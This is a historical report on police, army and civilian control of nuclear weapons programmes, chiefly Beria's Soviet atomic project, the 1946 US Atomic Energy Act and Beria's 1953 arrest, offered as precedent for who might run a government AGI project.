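# Security services in charge of strategic weapons projects, and what their record implies for AGI

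## What it means for a security service to run a weapons project

Several states have built nuclear weapons, or tried to, under the direction of their police, intelligence services or army. The Soviet Union gave its atomic project to Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the police. The army came to control Pakistan's programme, and in Iraq Saddam Hussein put a son-in-law in charge of the weapons industries. The United States Army ran the Manhattan Project until Congress moved the work to a civilian commission in 1946. In China, a committee of senior Communist Party leaders coordinated the programme.

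Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, has revived the question of who should run such a project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and that in 2025 the US Energy Secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". If a government starts such a program, an intelligence or military agency is an obvious candidate to run it, and nuclear weapons are the closest precedent.

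In June 1946, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, and Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, were told to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb by 1 June 1948, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946). They had to report their progress every month to the Special Committee, which supervised all Soviet atomic work. Lavrentiy Beria chaired the committee. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lavrentiy P. Beria*, he had taken over the secret police before the war. He gave up the ministerial post at the end of 1945 but kept his hold on the police.

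So the official who could have the two physicists arrested also held them to their deadlines. Kurchatov, Khariton and three managers had proposed the deadlines, and Stalin's government adopted them. The project missed the first one by about twenty months. A scientist who tells his supervisor that a plan is unrealistic normally risks his budget or, at worst, his job. Kurchatov and Khariton risked arrest, which may have affected the work and the honesty of the monthly reports.

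In this report, the *coercive apparatus* is the part of a state that can arrest, spy on or use force against people, meaning the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces. A *security service* is an agency within it whose work is internal policing, counter-espionage or secret intelligence. This excludes regular armies, because a secret police force can read a physicist's letters and arrest him, while an army in most countries has to leave civilians alone. *Strategic weapons* are nuclear weapons and the long-range missiles that carry them. *Oversight* is the power of outsiders such as legislatures, courts and inspectors to see what an agency does and to correct it.

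People often confuse *custody* of a finished weapon, which is physical possession, with *command authority*, which is the recognised right to order its use. The United States has kept the two separate for most of the nuclear age. The historical note *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the armed forces gained custody of nearly all American weapons from Eisenhower's presidency onwards but could not use them without the president's authority. This arrangement depends on the people who hold the warheads accepting that someone else has the right to order their use.

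### Four arrangements

A police chief can run the project, as Beria did, and his advantage is that he has a say over the spies, the builders and the physicists at once. When Stalin founded the Special Committee, he also put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence work on uranium and atomic bombs (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945). Many of the workers who built the plants were prisoners (David Holloway, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, 2004).

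A party committee can run a strategic weapons project. In China, the Central Special Committee, led by Premier Zhou Enlai, coordinated the ministries and the military from 1962. Its members enforced their decisions through their rank in the ruling party, so they did not need police files on the engineers.

An army can run a weapons project, as in Pakistan and the wartime United States. It brings discipline, engineers, land and a budget that few people question. Because it will also use the weapon, it has its own interest in how many are built and who keeps them.

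In another model, a civilian agency makes the weapons for the military, which states its needs and takes part in planning but does not manage the laboratories. The United States adopted this model in 1946.

Real programmes do not fit neatly into the police and army types. Stalin put two physicists, the head of the state planning agency and a senior party official, Georgy Malenkov, on Beria's committee. American generals depended on universities and private companies. Iraq's programme falls somewhere between the two types, and family ties also played a part. The organisation chart may not show who actually held control, so this needs checking in each case.

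### What a nuclear programme needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. For an explosion, this chain reaction has to run very fast, which takes a suitable material and enough of it in one place, the *critical mass*. The materials used in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium. Almost all the labour of making a bomb goes into getting this material, even though the amounts are small. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that British physicists in 1941 estimated that a bomb would need twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium.

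Any programme starts with uranium ore. Natural uranium is over 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. The two isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight) are chemically identical, so separating them, or *enrichment*, has to exploit a difference in mass of about one per cent. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), the US Department of Energy's short official history, describes the methods that American scientists tried. One bent a stream of charged atoms in a magnetic field, so that the lighter ones curved more. Another pushed uranium as a gas through barriers with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, and a third spun it in centrifuges. Enrichment requires factories because, with the laboratory instruments of 1940, a single machine would have taken twenty-seven thousand years to separate one gram.

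The alternative is to make plutonium in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the spent fuel. This route avoids the problem of separating isotopes, but it requires a large reactor, very pure materials and a chemical plant that handles intensely radioactive fuel. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942. It contained 400 tons of graphite and over fifty tons of uranium and uranium oxide, and at first it produced half a watt.

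The next step is to design the bomb. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another to make a critical mass. This doesn't work with plutonium, because some of its atoms split on their own, and the neutrons they release would set off the reaction before the pieces had fully met. Designers instead surround the plutonium with explosives that squeeze it inwards within millionths of a second, a method called *implosion*. The Americans tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 before they dropped one on Nagasaki, but they trusted the gun design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test.

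Last, the state needs a way to deliver the weapon. The Nagasaki bomb weighed 10,000 pounds and needed a heavy bomber to carry it. A missile needs a much lighter warhead that can survive launch and reentry, and developing one can take years more. The Soviet schedule of 1946 called for a ground test of the plutonium bomb by 1 January 1948 and a separate test from an aircraft by 1 March.

All this makes "the date a country got the bomb" ambiguous. It could be the date of the first reactor, the first test, the first bomb an aircraft could drop or the first warhead on a missile, and a programme may be fast at one step and slow at the next. Weapons also decay, so whoever has custody of them still depends on whoever runs the plants. The early American plutonium bombs needed polonium to start the reaction, and half of any stock of polonium is gone in 138 days. According to the Department of Energy's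 *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*, the Army worried in 1946 that if its reactors failed, the existing bombs would be useless within months.

### The Manhattan Project and the move to civilian control

American work on the bomb began under civilian scientists. Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime government's research office, brought in the Army in 1942. According to Gosling, he did so because the need for security favored using one of the armed forces, and the Army's Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants. Scientists then moved into a supporting role.

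Army control alone did not make the project fast. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a good site in Tennessee that the scientists pressed him to buy at once. General Leslie Groves replaced him as head of the project in September 1942, and within two days he had acted to get the site and secured a higher priority for materials. By Gosling's account, secrecy also helped Groves, because he could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics as long as the White House backed him. He spent about $2.2 billion, and at its peak the project employed some 130,000 people.

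Still, the people under Groves could tell him unwelcome things and sometimes went around him. Managers at DuPont, the chemical company he wanted to build and run a plutonium plant, told him they thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low, but they took the job. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of reactor work, decided to put the first reactor in the middle of Chicago without telling Groves. Groves spent several days with a group of scientists checking that it was safe, then let it go ahead. A Soviet physicist would probably not have tried this with Beria.

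After the war, the Army wanted to keep a strong role in atomic energy. The War Department helped draft the first bill on the subject, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have created a powerful commission with a strong military presence. Groves and Bush testified for it, but many of the project's scientists fought it. They had put up with military control in wartime, but argued that in peacetime it would severely restrict the free exchange of research. They also disliked the penalties for security breaches, up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge.

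Groves opposed McMahon's bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military presence too low, and because it gave civilians custody of the weapons. Truman disagreed, telling reporters in March 1946 that the armed forces should be consulted but that it was "a mistake to believe that only the military can guard the national security" (Truman Library 1946). Congress passed the bill in July and Truman signed it on 1 August. Both had come to think the Army's version gave the military too much power over the future of the technology, an argument the scientists had pressed hardest. Gosling adds a broader motive, a feeling that continued military control went against American traditions.

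According to TIME's *THE CONGRESS*, the senators on McMahon's committee agreed that the country should keep the secret and argued over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it, so the vote was not a vote for openness. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, but the armed forces kept some influence. A serving officer had to head the commission's weapons division, and a Military Liaison Committee could appeal the commission's decisions to the president through the service secretaries.

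The Army also did not manage the project especially well in the months before the commission took over on 1 January 1947. So many experienced people left Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, that the Army concluded it could no longer keep implosion bombs ready for war. Most of them wanted to go home after the war, and a civilian body might have lost them as well. But the episode counts against the idea that military management is enough to keep a weapons programme in good order.

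### Five questions for every case

Control of the American project changed openly and by law, and the organisation survived, so the project is a useful baseline for asking five questions about each of the other programmes.

1. Who appoints the head, and who can remove him? The Army picked Groves. Under the 1946 Act the president named the five commissioners, the Senate had to confirm them, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

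2. Who may inspect the work? Wartime secrecy kept nearly everyone out, but the Act provided for Congress to be "currently informed". Stalin's order of August 1945 went the other way and denied outsiders any right even to ask for information about the project without special permission.

3. What happens to people who object? American scientists campaigned against a bill that their own general supported, and won. Civilian control did not make dissent free, however: in 1954 the commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, after hearings that went into his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who complained to Stalin about Beria, lost his institute for seven years, as his son told PBS.

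4. Who holds the finished weapon, and is it the same person who may order its use? Congress gave custody to the civilian commission over Groves's objection, and the military got it later, while command authority stayed with the president throughout.

5. What happens when the ruler or the project's chief falls? Roosevelt died in April 1945, and only then did Truman learn of the Manhattan Project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Groves stayed in his post and the first test took place three months later. The Soviet Union faced a harder version in 1953, when Stalin died in March and his successors arrested Beria in June.

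## The Soviet atomic project under Beria, 1945 to 1953

Soviet work on an atomic bomb began in 1942 as a small research project outside police control. Beria already had good evidence that a bomb was possible. He headed the NKVD, the commissariat that ran the police, the labour camps and much of Soviet foreign intelligence. In October 1941 his London office sent Moscow a secret report, supplied by a spy, in which British physicists concluded that they could build a uranium bomb in two to three years.

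Nobody in Moscow acted on the report for almost a year. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian David Holloway attributes the delay to the German advance on Moscow and to Beria's fear that the material from his British spies was too good and might be a trap. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, a KGB officer later wrote that Beria suspected a plot to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future. However, three staff members of the Kurchatov Institute, Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, write in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (2025) that Beria treated the reports with the utmost care and sent Stalin a summary. But the summary dates from 6 October 1942, eight days after Stalin had ordered physicists to resume work on uranium. Kurchatov read the British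 report that autumn and judged that very good physicists had written it, a judgement Beria's officers did not know enough physics to make.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, supervised the project at first, and it grew slowly. On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the situation "remains completely unsatisfactory" and asked for his help (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944, published by the Wilson Center). On 3 December the State Defence Committee, the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired, put Beria in charge of the uranium work.

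Uranium mining changed first under Beria. The biologist Zhores Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, writes that at the end of 1944 the Soviet uranium industry employed only five hundred people, because volunteers would not go to the Central Asian mines. Donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms. Within a week of Beria's appointment, Stalin moved the mines to the NKVD, and by August 1945 the NKVD had 2,295 prisoners working there. The rest of the project was still mostly a laboratory, and in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people. That summer spies reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July, but the Soviet leaders still felt no urgency. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority.

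### Decree 9887

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed decree 9887 of the State Defence Committee. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has all thirteen clauses in English.

Clause 1 of Stalin's decree named the nine members of the Special Committee. They were Beria, Malenkov, the planning chief Nikolai Voznesensky, the physicists Kurchatov and Kapitsa, and four administrators. Of the administrators, Mikhail Pervukhin had been monitoring the uranium work since 1943, Boris Vannikov ran the munitions industry, Avraami Zavenyagin was an NKVD general, and Vasily Makhnev became the committee's secretary. Clause 2 put the committee in charge of everything from research to the bomb, including uranium deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Clause 3 set up a Technical Council of eleven, eight of them scientists, to examine research plans and plant designs before they reached the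 committee.

Clause 4 created the First Chief Directorate, the agency that ran the institutes and plants from day to day. Clause 5 required the committee to draw up a work plan for Stalin's approval. Clause 6 allowed it to issue orders that other departments had to obey, and to take anything that needed a government decision straight to Stalin. The committee also received its own staff and an account at the State Bank.

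Clauses 7 to 9 covered money. The committee decided how much funding, labour and material the directorate needed, and the planners had to enter the total under "Special Expenditures". Voznesensky had to set up a branch of the planning agency just for this work, under a deputy whom Stalin freed from all other duties. The directorate's institutes and plants did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities.

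These powers mattered because Soviet factories had little reason to make anything new. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov 1991) describes how a Moscow plant was late in building a turbine that Kapitsa had invented for liquefying air. In the autumn of 1938 the government ordered the plant to build ten by the end of the next year. The managers cared more about their normal output quota, and Kapitsa did not see the first one running until the summer of 1940. Factory managers could not delay the Special Committee's orders in this way.

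In clause 10 Stalin released Vannikov from the munitions industry to head the directorate, with Zavenyagin as his first deputy. Clause 11 banned outside requests for information, barred everyone from interfering in the directorate's work without special permission from the State Defence Committee, and sent all records to the Special Committee alone. Clause 12 gave the committee ten days to propose which institutes and factories it should take over. Clause 13 gave Beria control of atomic espionage, including that of military intelligence, which was not part of his own service.

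The decree was secret even from people it appointed. Only Beria, Molotov, Voznesensky, Malenkov and the politician Anastas Mikoyan received the full text. Others got only the clauses that concerned them, and neither Kurchatov nor Kapitsa is on the distribution list. Limiting each person to the information their task requires is called *compartmentalisation*.

On paper, a government committee ran the project, not the police. Beria, its chairman, stopped being People's Commissar for Internal Affairs at the end of 1945, or in January 1946 by Kozhevnikov's dating, so he did not formally head the police for most of the project's life. But he remained a deputy head of the government, the men who took over the police were loyal to him, and the project relied on police methods, officers and prisoners.

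### How the project worked

Beria knew no physics and mostly relied on Kurchatov for technical questions. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote Evgeny Velikhov, a later head of their institute, who read the committee's minutes and found ordinary working meetings in which Kurchatov said what he needed and Beria turned it into state orders. The institute is named after Kurchatov and has an interest in giving him a large role, but Holloway also says that he had broader responsibilities than anyone in the Manhattan Project. For example, Kurchatov chose a graphite reactor because he expected it to produce plutonium a year sooner than one using heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. Abram Alikhanov, another physicist on the Technical Council, argued for heavy water, but the directorate gave Kurchatov's design priority.

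Beria also kept the other routes going. Kozhevnikov writes that the managers gave similar tasks to two separate groups to compare their results, and suggests that Beria may have wanted to keep the scientists dependent on him. The Americans also tried several methods at once, because they did not know which would work, so the parallel efforts are weak evidence about Beria's motives.

Stalin offered rewards as well as threats. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest path. He also said the state could let several thousand people live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. Kurchatov recorded this after the meeting in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946). He also noted misgivings at the meeting about whether several leading physicists, including Kapitsa, were working for the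 country's benefit.

Each nuclear plant had a secret police officer titled "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director. Khariton told Holloway that one of them leaned over to him at a banquet and mentioned how many letters he got denouncing Khariton, adding that he did not believe any of them. Beria could also protect people. When a party group attacked the physicist Lev Altshuler for defending genetics, which the party had condemned, Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler, who kept his job. Khariton later wrote that Beria "personified evil in the country's modern history" but was also "a first class manager", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

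Beria did not trust what his scientists showed him. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was working. At the plutonium plant, he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew that a piece of metal was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria answered that someone could have heated it. Beria could have people shot, so he had reason to expect them to hide failures. But he could not read the instruments himself, so he needed some other way to check.

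Beria set up Department S in the NKVD to handle atomic intelligence. In November 1945 he told Stalin that he had sent a group to Denmark, where the physicist Niels Bohr had just returned from America (*Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, 1945). Kurchatov read the stolen American and British papers, but he could not tell most of his colleagues that they existed. He proposed promising lines of research at seminars, and the physicists worked them out for themselves. Many came to admire his intuition, or believed that another secret group was working on the same problem.

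Kurchatov could compare his colleagues' results with American ones without their knowing. This also protected the project against the deception that Beria had feared, because physicists who repeated the calculations would probably have found a planted error. But it meant that they redid some work that others had already done. In the late 1940s the project used the same approach on the hydrogen bomb. Yakov Zeldovich's team received the American ideas that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on, while Igor Tamm's team worked without them. Andrei Sakharov, a young member of Tamm's team, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested first.

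### Kapitsa's letters

Kapitsa, a famous low-temperature physicist, was the only member of the Special Committee who complained to Stalin about Beria in writing. He had worked in Cambridge until 1934, when the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning there after a visit home. He ran the state's oxygen industry and was used to writing to Stalin. On 3 October 1945 he wrote to Stalin that it was time for men like Beria "to begin to learn more respect for scientists", and asked to leave the project.

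Stalin did not answer, so Kapitsa wrote again on 25 November, this time about how the project worked. He wanted one plan instead of many parallel efforts, and he proposed requiring a scientist's signature on administrators' orders. He wrote that Beria was a conductor who waved the baton but did not understand the score. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, because it was useful advice and not a denunciation.

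Kozhevnikov thinks that Kapitsa, who is sometimes remembered as a scientist who refused to build the bomb, probably wanted to run the scientific side of the project himself and did not expect Stalin to accept his resignation. In his letters, Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power to do things his way. Kozhevnikov reads his remark about judging people by what they had accomplished as a familiar criticism of Kurchatov. Kapitsa's son also told PBS that his father and Beria were rivals.

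Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee in December 1945 but left him the oxygen industry and his institute. In April 1946 he sent Kapitsa a friendly note about meeting some day. The government then ordered a review of the oxygen work. A first commission approved Kapitsa's newest machine, but the government widened the inquiry and added three engineers whom he regarded as opponents, and they produced a much harsher report. In August he lost both the oxygen post and the institute, officially because his apparatus had failed. No document shows that Beria arranged this, though Kozhevnikov thinks it likely. Kapitsa carried on with small experiments at his country house and got his institute back in 1955, after Beria's fall.

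So a physicist of his fame could attack the head of the project and stay out of prison, but Stalin did not adopt his proposals. Quietly staying away was safer. Sakharov declined to join the atomic project a couple of times before he was drawn into the hydrogen bomb work, and nobody punished him.

### Prisoners, closed cities and captured Germans

Beria's police also supplied the labour. The project's main sites were closed cities, which appeared on paper under the name of another town and a post office box number. Arzamas-16, where Khariton's team designed the bomb, was really the old monastery town of Sarov. Medvedev gives these numbers of prisoners:

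| Site | Work | Prisoners | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk-40, Urals | Plutonium | 20,376 | End of 1947 |
| Arzamas-16 | Bomb design and assembly | More than 10,000 | End of 1947 |
| Sverdlovsk-44, Urals | Uranium enrichment | More than 18,000 | 1950–51 |
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | Uranium mining | 7,210 | 1950 |

*The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, in The Moscow Times, cites a CIA document with a higher figure, about 60,000 convicts at Chelyabinsk-40. Medvedev's total for all builders there in 1948, including soldiers, is only 45,000. His number is more exact and looks more reliable, but the two figures may be for different dates, and nobody has settled the matter. Many of the soldiers had lived under German occupation or in German camps. The state treated them as suspect, and they were not much freer than the prisoners.

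Prisoners were a minority of the total workforce. Holloway cites official figures that put the total at more than 600,000 people in 1951, including about 200,000 uranium miners in Eastern Europe and over 200,000 construction workers. A year earlier, the CIA had estimated it at 460,000.

Secrecy could keep people captive after their release. In August 1948 the authorities at Arzamas-16 freed 2,292 prisoners under an amnesty, expecting many to stay on as civilian workers. That December the interior ministry ordered that 2,000 freed prisoners from the site be sent to a special camp in the Magadan region, in the far north-east, where they could not reveal the bomb centre's location. Some soldiers who had built Chelyabinsk-40 went to the same region with their wives and children. The CIA's *Restricted Zone of Pobeda and Atomic Plant* describes a zone where the state security ministry arrested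 and tried anyone, including free villagers, who left without permission.

The NKVD searched its camps for geologists, chemists, mechanics and others with useful training. It also ran prison laboratories, where convicted scientists worked in their own fields under guard. At one, Laboratory B in the Urals, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky studied the effects of radiation while serving a ten-year sentence.

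About 200 specialists came from defeated Germany, many with little choice. The most valuable was Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the German project and did the same for the Soviet one. Stalin made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this uranium saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

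### Copying the American bomb

Kurchatov chose to make plutonium first because uranium was scarce, and a reactor uses up only a little of the uranium-235 in its fuel. Fuchs had told Moscow that spontaneous fission would ruin a plutonium gun bomb, and he had described the American implosion design in detail. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to build a bomb quickly and decided to copy the American design. Beria had good reason to like this choice, because the Americans had already shown that the design worked. The Soviet engineers probably did not copy every part, since an exact copy would have cost more.

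The enrichment plants struggled and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so a uranium bomb would have come later still. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet its original dates.

On 29 August 1949 the team exploded the bomb on a 37.5-metre tower in the steppe of Kazakhstan. Zavenyagin had travelled with it by rail. Soon afterwards Beria drove over to Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946, and asked whether this one had looked the same. Scientists later told a story that Beria had a list of punishments in case the test failed, and that he used the same list to award honours when it succeeded. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but 843 participants did receive honours that October.

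Beria paid close attention to American decisions. In the summer of 1949 his physicists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb, but he did not act because he was busy with the coming atomic test. When President Truman announced an American hydrogen bomb programme at the end of January 1950, Beria at once asked Kurchatov and others for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within about four weeks. The project tested Sakharov's design in August 1953, weeks after Beria's colleagues had arrested him.

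### Radiation at the plutonium plant

The worst known accident of these years began in the first production reactor at Chelyabinsk-40. The reactor held about 150 tonnes of uranium in small blocks, inside aluminium tubes that ran through graphite, and water flowed through the tubes to cool the blocks. By January 1949 the tubes had corroded and were leaking water into the graphite, and the operators shut the reactor down on 20 January.

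Workers could have dropped the reactor's uranium blocks into the pool of water below, as they normally did. This was safer, but it would have damaged many of the thin casings, and the project did not have enough fresh uranium for a second load. The alternative was to pull the blocks up into the hall above the reactor and sort them by hand. According to Medvedev, Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov jointly chose to save the uranium, though Kurchatov knew that the blocks were dangerously radioactive. Workers sorted 39,000 blocks in 39 days. Efim Slavsky, the reactor's chief engineer, later wrote that all the men at the site took part, including thousands of prisoners. Kurchatov also sorted blocks in the hall, which probably damaged his health.

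Nobody knows how many people this killed. Medvedev believes there were more victims than among the people who fought the Chernobyl disaster, but he has no count, and the prisoners had no dosimeters to measure their radiation exposure. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain. Holloway says the reactor closed for a year, which is hard to reconcile with the plant having made enough plutonium for a bomb by mid-1949.

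The records for regular employees are better. Many countries now limit radiation workers to an average dose of 0.02 sieverts a year. The average at the plant in 1951 was 0.3 sieverts, according to *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers occupationally exposed*, and 17 per cent of the workers it covers received more than 1 sievert in total. Medvedev's average for the same year is about 1.1 sieverts, but it covers only the part of the plant that extracted the plutonium, which was probably among the most contaminated places to work. According to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, employees' average total dose was higher than that of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors in the main long-term study, and far higher than that of workers at Hanford, the American plutonium site.

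Counts of illness also differ. Medvedev cites official data on 2,089 workers with radiation sickness. The 2026 study *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* reports 43 workers with the acute form, which follows a sudden high dose. Most of the 2,089 probably fell ill after months or years of exposure. Neither source counts the prisoners properly. A doctor at the site remembered treating 13 of them in 1951, after they had dug a trench in contaminated soil beside the extraction plant. One had received a fatal dose.

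The same plant poured 76 million cubic metres of liquid waste into the Techa river, and about 95 per cent of the radioactivity went in between March 1950 and November 1951, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. People downstream drank the water and used it for their animals and gardens. Nobody told them what was in the river because the plant was secret, and local officials had no right to ask under clause 11.

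Estimates of how many people this affected depend on whom they include. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* gives 28,000 people in the riverside villages. Medvedev cites an official total of 124,000 for the whole floodplain, including 28,000 who received high doses, and 935 recorded cases of radiation sickness. The state moved about 8,000 people away from the river, but by his account not until 1955.

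## Beria's arrest and who took over the Soviet bomb in 1953

On 5 March 1953, while Stalin was dying, his colleagues met and divided up the government. Beria nominated Malenkov as premier. Malenkov then named Beria a first deputy premier, along with Molotov, the defence minister Nikolai Bulganin and Lazar Kaganovich, an old associate of Stalin's. Beria also took over the ministry of internal affairs (MVD), which absorbed the separate state security ministry. He continued to chair the Special Committee, so he again officially ran both the police and the bomb project.

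The Presidium, a body of about ten men, led the Communist Party. Löwenhardt, Ozinga and van Ree write that a few of its members held the real power, and that these men represented the security police, the party apparatus and the state bureaucracy. That list omits the army, which decided the outcome within four months.

In *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, Joseph Torigian, a historian of Soviet and Chinese power struggles, writes that Beria tried hard to be liked. He banned torture, reopened the case of the doctors whom Stalin's police had accused of a plot, and released Molotov's wife from prison. The reforms were popular, which alarmed his colleagues because he issued them in the name of his ministry, the MVD, rather than the party. He also had the MVD gather figures on arrests and on local officials in Lithuania and Ukraine, and circulated its memoranda alongside the party's decisions.

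His colleagues were more afraid of his files. The MVD had listening equipment, and its archives could incriminate almost anyone who had risen under Stalin. Bulganin later said that the leaders had confiscated recordings of several of them from Beria. Under interrogation Beria denied ordering any such eavesdropping. Torigian thinks nobody may ever know whether he meant to use what he had, but the possibility was enough to frighten his colleagues.

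### The arrest

Nikita Khrushchev, a party secretary with less formal authority than Beria, Malenkov or Molotov, privately sounded out the other members of the Presidium about removing Beria. He believed that Beria could order his guards to arrest anyone who raised the idea openly. The plotters therefore needed armed men from outside the police. One marshal refused, but General Kirill Moskalenko and Marshal Georgy Zhukov agreed. Zhukov believed that Beria had once tried to have him arrested.

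On 26 June the officers waited in a room next to the Presidium's meeting. No transcript has turned up, and the accounts conflict. In his memoirs Khrushchev writes that he proposed removing Beria from his posts, that Malenkov lost his nerve and pressed a hidden button to call the officers, and that nobody took a vote. But Khrushchev told an adviser that there had been a vote. In his draft notes for the meeting, Malenkov proposed only to remove Beria as deputy premier and have him run the oil industry. Anastas Mikoyan, another Presidium member, said this was all he had agreed to. When the officers came in, several members jumped up, and Zhukov had to calm them.

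The army then had to keep Beria away from his own police. Around midnight, thirty armed officers replaced the Kremlin guards around the building where he was held, and the army took him to a garrison and later to an underground bunker. The commander of the Moscow Military Region, Pavel Artemyev, had once commanded NKVD troops and supported Beria, so at Zhukov's suggestion the plotters organised an exercise in another city that he had to attend, and Moskalenko replaced him. Moskalenko brought two tank divisions into the capital, and troops surrounded the MVD's buildings. The police did not resist.

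The plotters told others that Beria had been about to seize power. The CIA's *Purge of L.P. Beria* (1954) cites reports or rumours from at least four sources that he moved two MVD divisions into the Moscow area. But the agency had also heard that the party sent selected officials a secret document with the same story, so all of these reports may have originated with the plotters. Torigian finds no reliable evidence of a planned coup. Molotov later called the claim "foolishness, but we believed it".

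### The charge about the hydrogen bomb

From 2 to 7 July the leaders justified the arrest to the Central Committee, the larger party body that formally appointed the Presidium. They did not allow Beria to attend. Malenkov accused him, among many other charges, of ordering preparations for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test on his own authority.

Zavenyagin, the NKVD general on the Special Committee, spoke on the evening of 3 July. The extracts in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria's Views* (1953) include his remarks on East Germany, where the leaders accused Beria of wanting to abandon socialism. Zavenyagin said that East German mines produced perhaps as much uranium as the Americans had, and that Beria knew this and should have told the Central Committee. Zavenyagin had known it too, but kept quiet until Beria, his superior, was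 under arrest in a bunker.

Makhnev, the Special Committee's secretary, also turned on Beria, its former chairman. He claimed that Beria had made decisions about KB-11 (the bomb laboratory at Arzamas-16), heavy water and a rocket test without the knowledge of the party or the government.

The order that created KB-11 contradicts part of this. The Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, issued it in April 1946, and *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, reprints it. If Makhnev meant the founding of the laboratory, he was wrong, and as the committee's secretary he was in a good position to know that.

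Malenkov's charge has a similar weakness. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* traces the hydrogen bomb through the government's decisions. In February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered a test of a first model for June 1952. The designers could not meet that date, and on 29 December 1951 the council moved the test to March 1953. The physicists signed their final report on 15 June 1953, eleven days before Beria's arrest. Any order Beria gave that spring to prepare the overdue test carried out a decision the government had made under Stalin.

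Malenkov may have been telling the truth about his own ignorance. The Special Committee took its drafts straight to Stalin, so he could sign a "Council of Ministers" resolution on the bomb without the ministers having discussed it. Sakharov, who did not need to justify a purge, wrote in his memoirs that Beria's circle had kept information about the hydrogen bomb from Malenkov, which shocked him. Malenkov was a founding member of the committee, so evidently even its members were not always told. According to PBS, Khrushchev got his first full briefing on nuclear weapons only in September 1953 and said he could not sleep for several days afterwards.

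The charge was wrong that Beria invented the test but probably right that he treated it as his own business after Stalin's death. By then the only person he had reported to was gone, and nobody had agreed who should replace him. The arrangement had at least one outside check under Stalin, but it may have had none in the spring of 1953.

The plenum is unreliable evidence on almost everything else. The Cold War International History Project, which published extracts, calls the transcripts theatrical. Malenkov told the plenum that Beria had wanted a bourgeois Germany, but at another plenum in January 1955 Khrushchev said that Malenkov had been "entirely together" with Beria on this (the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955)). Khrushchev was attacking Malenkov by then, so he had his own reasons to say it.

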